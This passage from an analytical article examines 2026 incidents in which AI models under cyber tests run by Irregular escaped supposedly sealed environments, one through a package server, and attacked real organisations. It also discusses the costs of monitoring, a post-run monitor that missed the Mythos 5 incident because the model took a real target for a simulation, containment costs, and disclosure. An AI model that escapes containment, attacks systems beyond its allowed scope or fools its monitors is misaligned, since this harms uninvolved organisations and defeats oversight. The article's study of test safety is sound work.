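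A rough calculation supports Elze. If a monitor gave a false alarm on 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would produce about 1,410 false alarms for six real incidents, but checking them at ten minutes each would take 235 hours and cost $23,500 at $100 an hour. In a sealed environment, testers could even more simply stop any run that connects to anything except the model, without having to distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

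It also can't be misled by a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, did detect the behaviour reliably.

It was even less clear who was responsible for disclosure. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations itself, while OpenAI says they were notified but doesn't say by whom. Lawyers for all sides had to work out whether Irregular could share transcripts with the developers, according to an earlier Hebrew report in Globes. Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' public comments, but Google's disclosure came five weeks after that report and seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Neither Irregular nor the developers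 have said publicly whether they informed regulators.

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was supposed to review them. Casar (2026) called the company's reply insufficient and said nothing in it suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Developers and vendors could state in their contracts who reviews the logs, who contacts victims and how quickly, and that the vendor may warn its other customers at once. The organisations that the models attacked have the strongest claim to a prompt warning because they never agreed to take part in a test.

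### One vendor for four developers

Suppose a realistic test environment costs $500,000 to build and has a 5% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. Four developers would pay $2 million in total to build their own, but sharing one would reduce each developer's cost from $500,000 to $125,000.

| | Four separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2 million | $500,000 |
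| Chance that at least one developer is affected | 18.5% | 5% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.0006% | 5% |
| Average number of developers affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Sharing an environment doesn't increase the average number of developers affected by faults, but any fault affects all of them. The developers could spend another $500,000 on independent checks of the shared environment and still pay half as much as they would for four separate ones. A specialist may also make fewer mistakes than four less experienced teams, in which case sharing would be safer on average.

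A shared fault is easier to trace once somebody finds it. Anthropic's discovery led to warnings for the other developers within days, whereas a fault in an environment that only Anthropic used would have given them little information about their own environments. But when Irregular paused the affected evaluations, it interrupted testing for several developers at once, and they had few alternatives. CNBC counts Irregular among a small number of organisations that can run advanced cyber tests, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

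This may be why the incidents did Irregular little commercial damage. Co-founder Omer Nevo says in Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm* that the company lost no clients and that its relationships with them grew stronger. In late September, Gilad (2026) reported in Globes that Irregular was about to raise money at a $1.5 billion valuation. Customers with so few other options can't put much pressure on a vendor to explain its mistakes.

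### What the response cost

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until it had new rules in place, and briefly paused its internal cyber tests. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still out of use at the end of August. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. AISI stopped the related tests and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

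Neither company has published what this cost. If the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude examined in Anthropic's second review averaged 115,000 tokens, as HAL's did, reading them would have cost about $5.3 million at the list price of $5 per million tokens. Having Claude read all 481 million transcripts, without the cheap first scan, would have cost about $277 million. The real cost was probably lower, because Anthropic pays less than list price for its own model and many of the transcripts may have been shorter.

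Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $600,000 a week. The move began in April, before the company knew of any incident, so it was part of the wider cost of containing more capable models, not a response to the failed tests. Anthropic largely overlooked outside evaluations in this work.

Some of the new costs will recur with every test. Anthropic now runs its high-risk internal tests in more isolated environments and has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside testers working on models with reduced safeguards now need hardened environments and continuous monitoring. Irregular is expanding manual review and has set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about security.

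These checks also take time, and Irregular usually had only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Anthropic's incidents came from runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest would have taken almost half of a 72-hour schedule. If developers demand better containment but keep the same deadlines, vendors will have to run fewer tests or hire more people.

### How realistic should a hacking test be?

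Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers rely on it. A test without that access may underestimate how much a model can help attackers. AISI left access on for the same reason. It now wants testers to justify access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default, and it is building controls that restrict what agents can reach. Anthropic blocks internet access by default.

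Limited access is safer than an open connection, but not completely safe. OpenAI's test environment allowed agents to install packages through a single server, and the agents got out through that server. Each permitted connection therefore needs its own security checks, which add to the cost of realistic testing.

Testers want a simulated company to look real, but they also want the model to recognize a real company and stop. A model that has learned to expect realistic simulations can easily treat a real target as another simulation, as Mythos 5 did. Clear limits on which systems the model may attack work better than relying on it to distinguish real from simulated ones.

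Testers could keep most runs offline and use a few closely supervised online runs to check whether internet access matters. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks in 500 offline runs and 60% in 30 runs with restricted internet access. The margin of error for the difference is about 18 points, so the 20-point gain would be just large enough to suggest that the offline test underestimates the model. If the two scores were close, 30 runs could still miss a moderate benefit, but testers would have less reason to accept the risk of more online runs.

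Another option is to simulate the internet, as AISI did in its later exercises for Astra. An attack on a simulated software project can't harm the people who maintain a real one, and testers can repeat it hundreds of times. But Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation. This matters less when testing hacking skill than when testing whether the model respects limits, so the case for a live connection is weaker for capability tests.

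Irregular has promised a white paper on these questions, including standards for internet access, but gave no publication date in its August report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, compares current testing to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands. Lahav responds in The Indian Express that more AI hacks will come, but that the technology will also help people find and repair weaknesses. That may prove true, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that Irregular and its customers failed to check whether a supposedly sealed network was connected to the internet.
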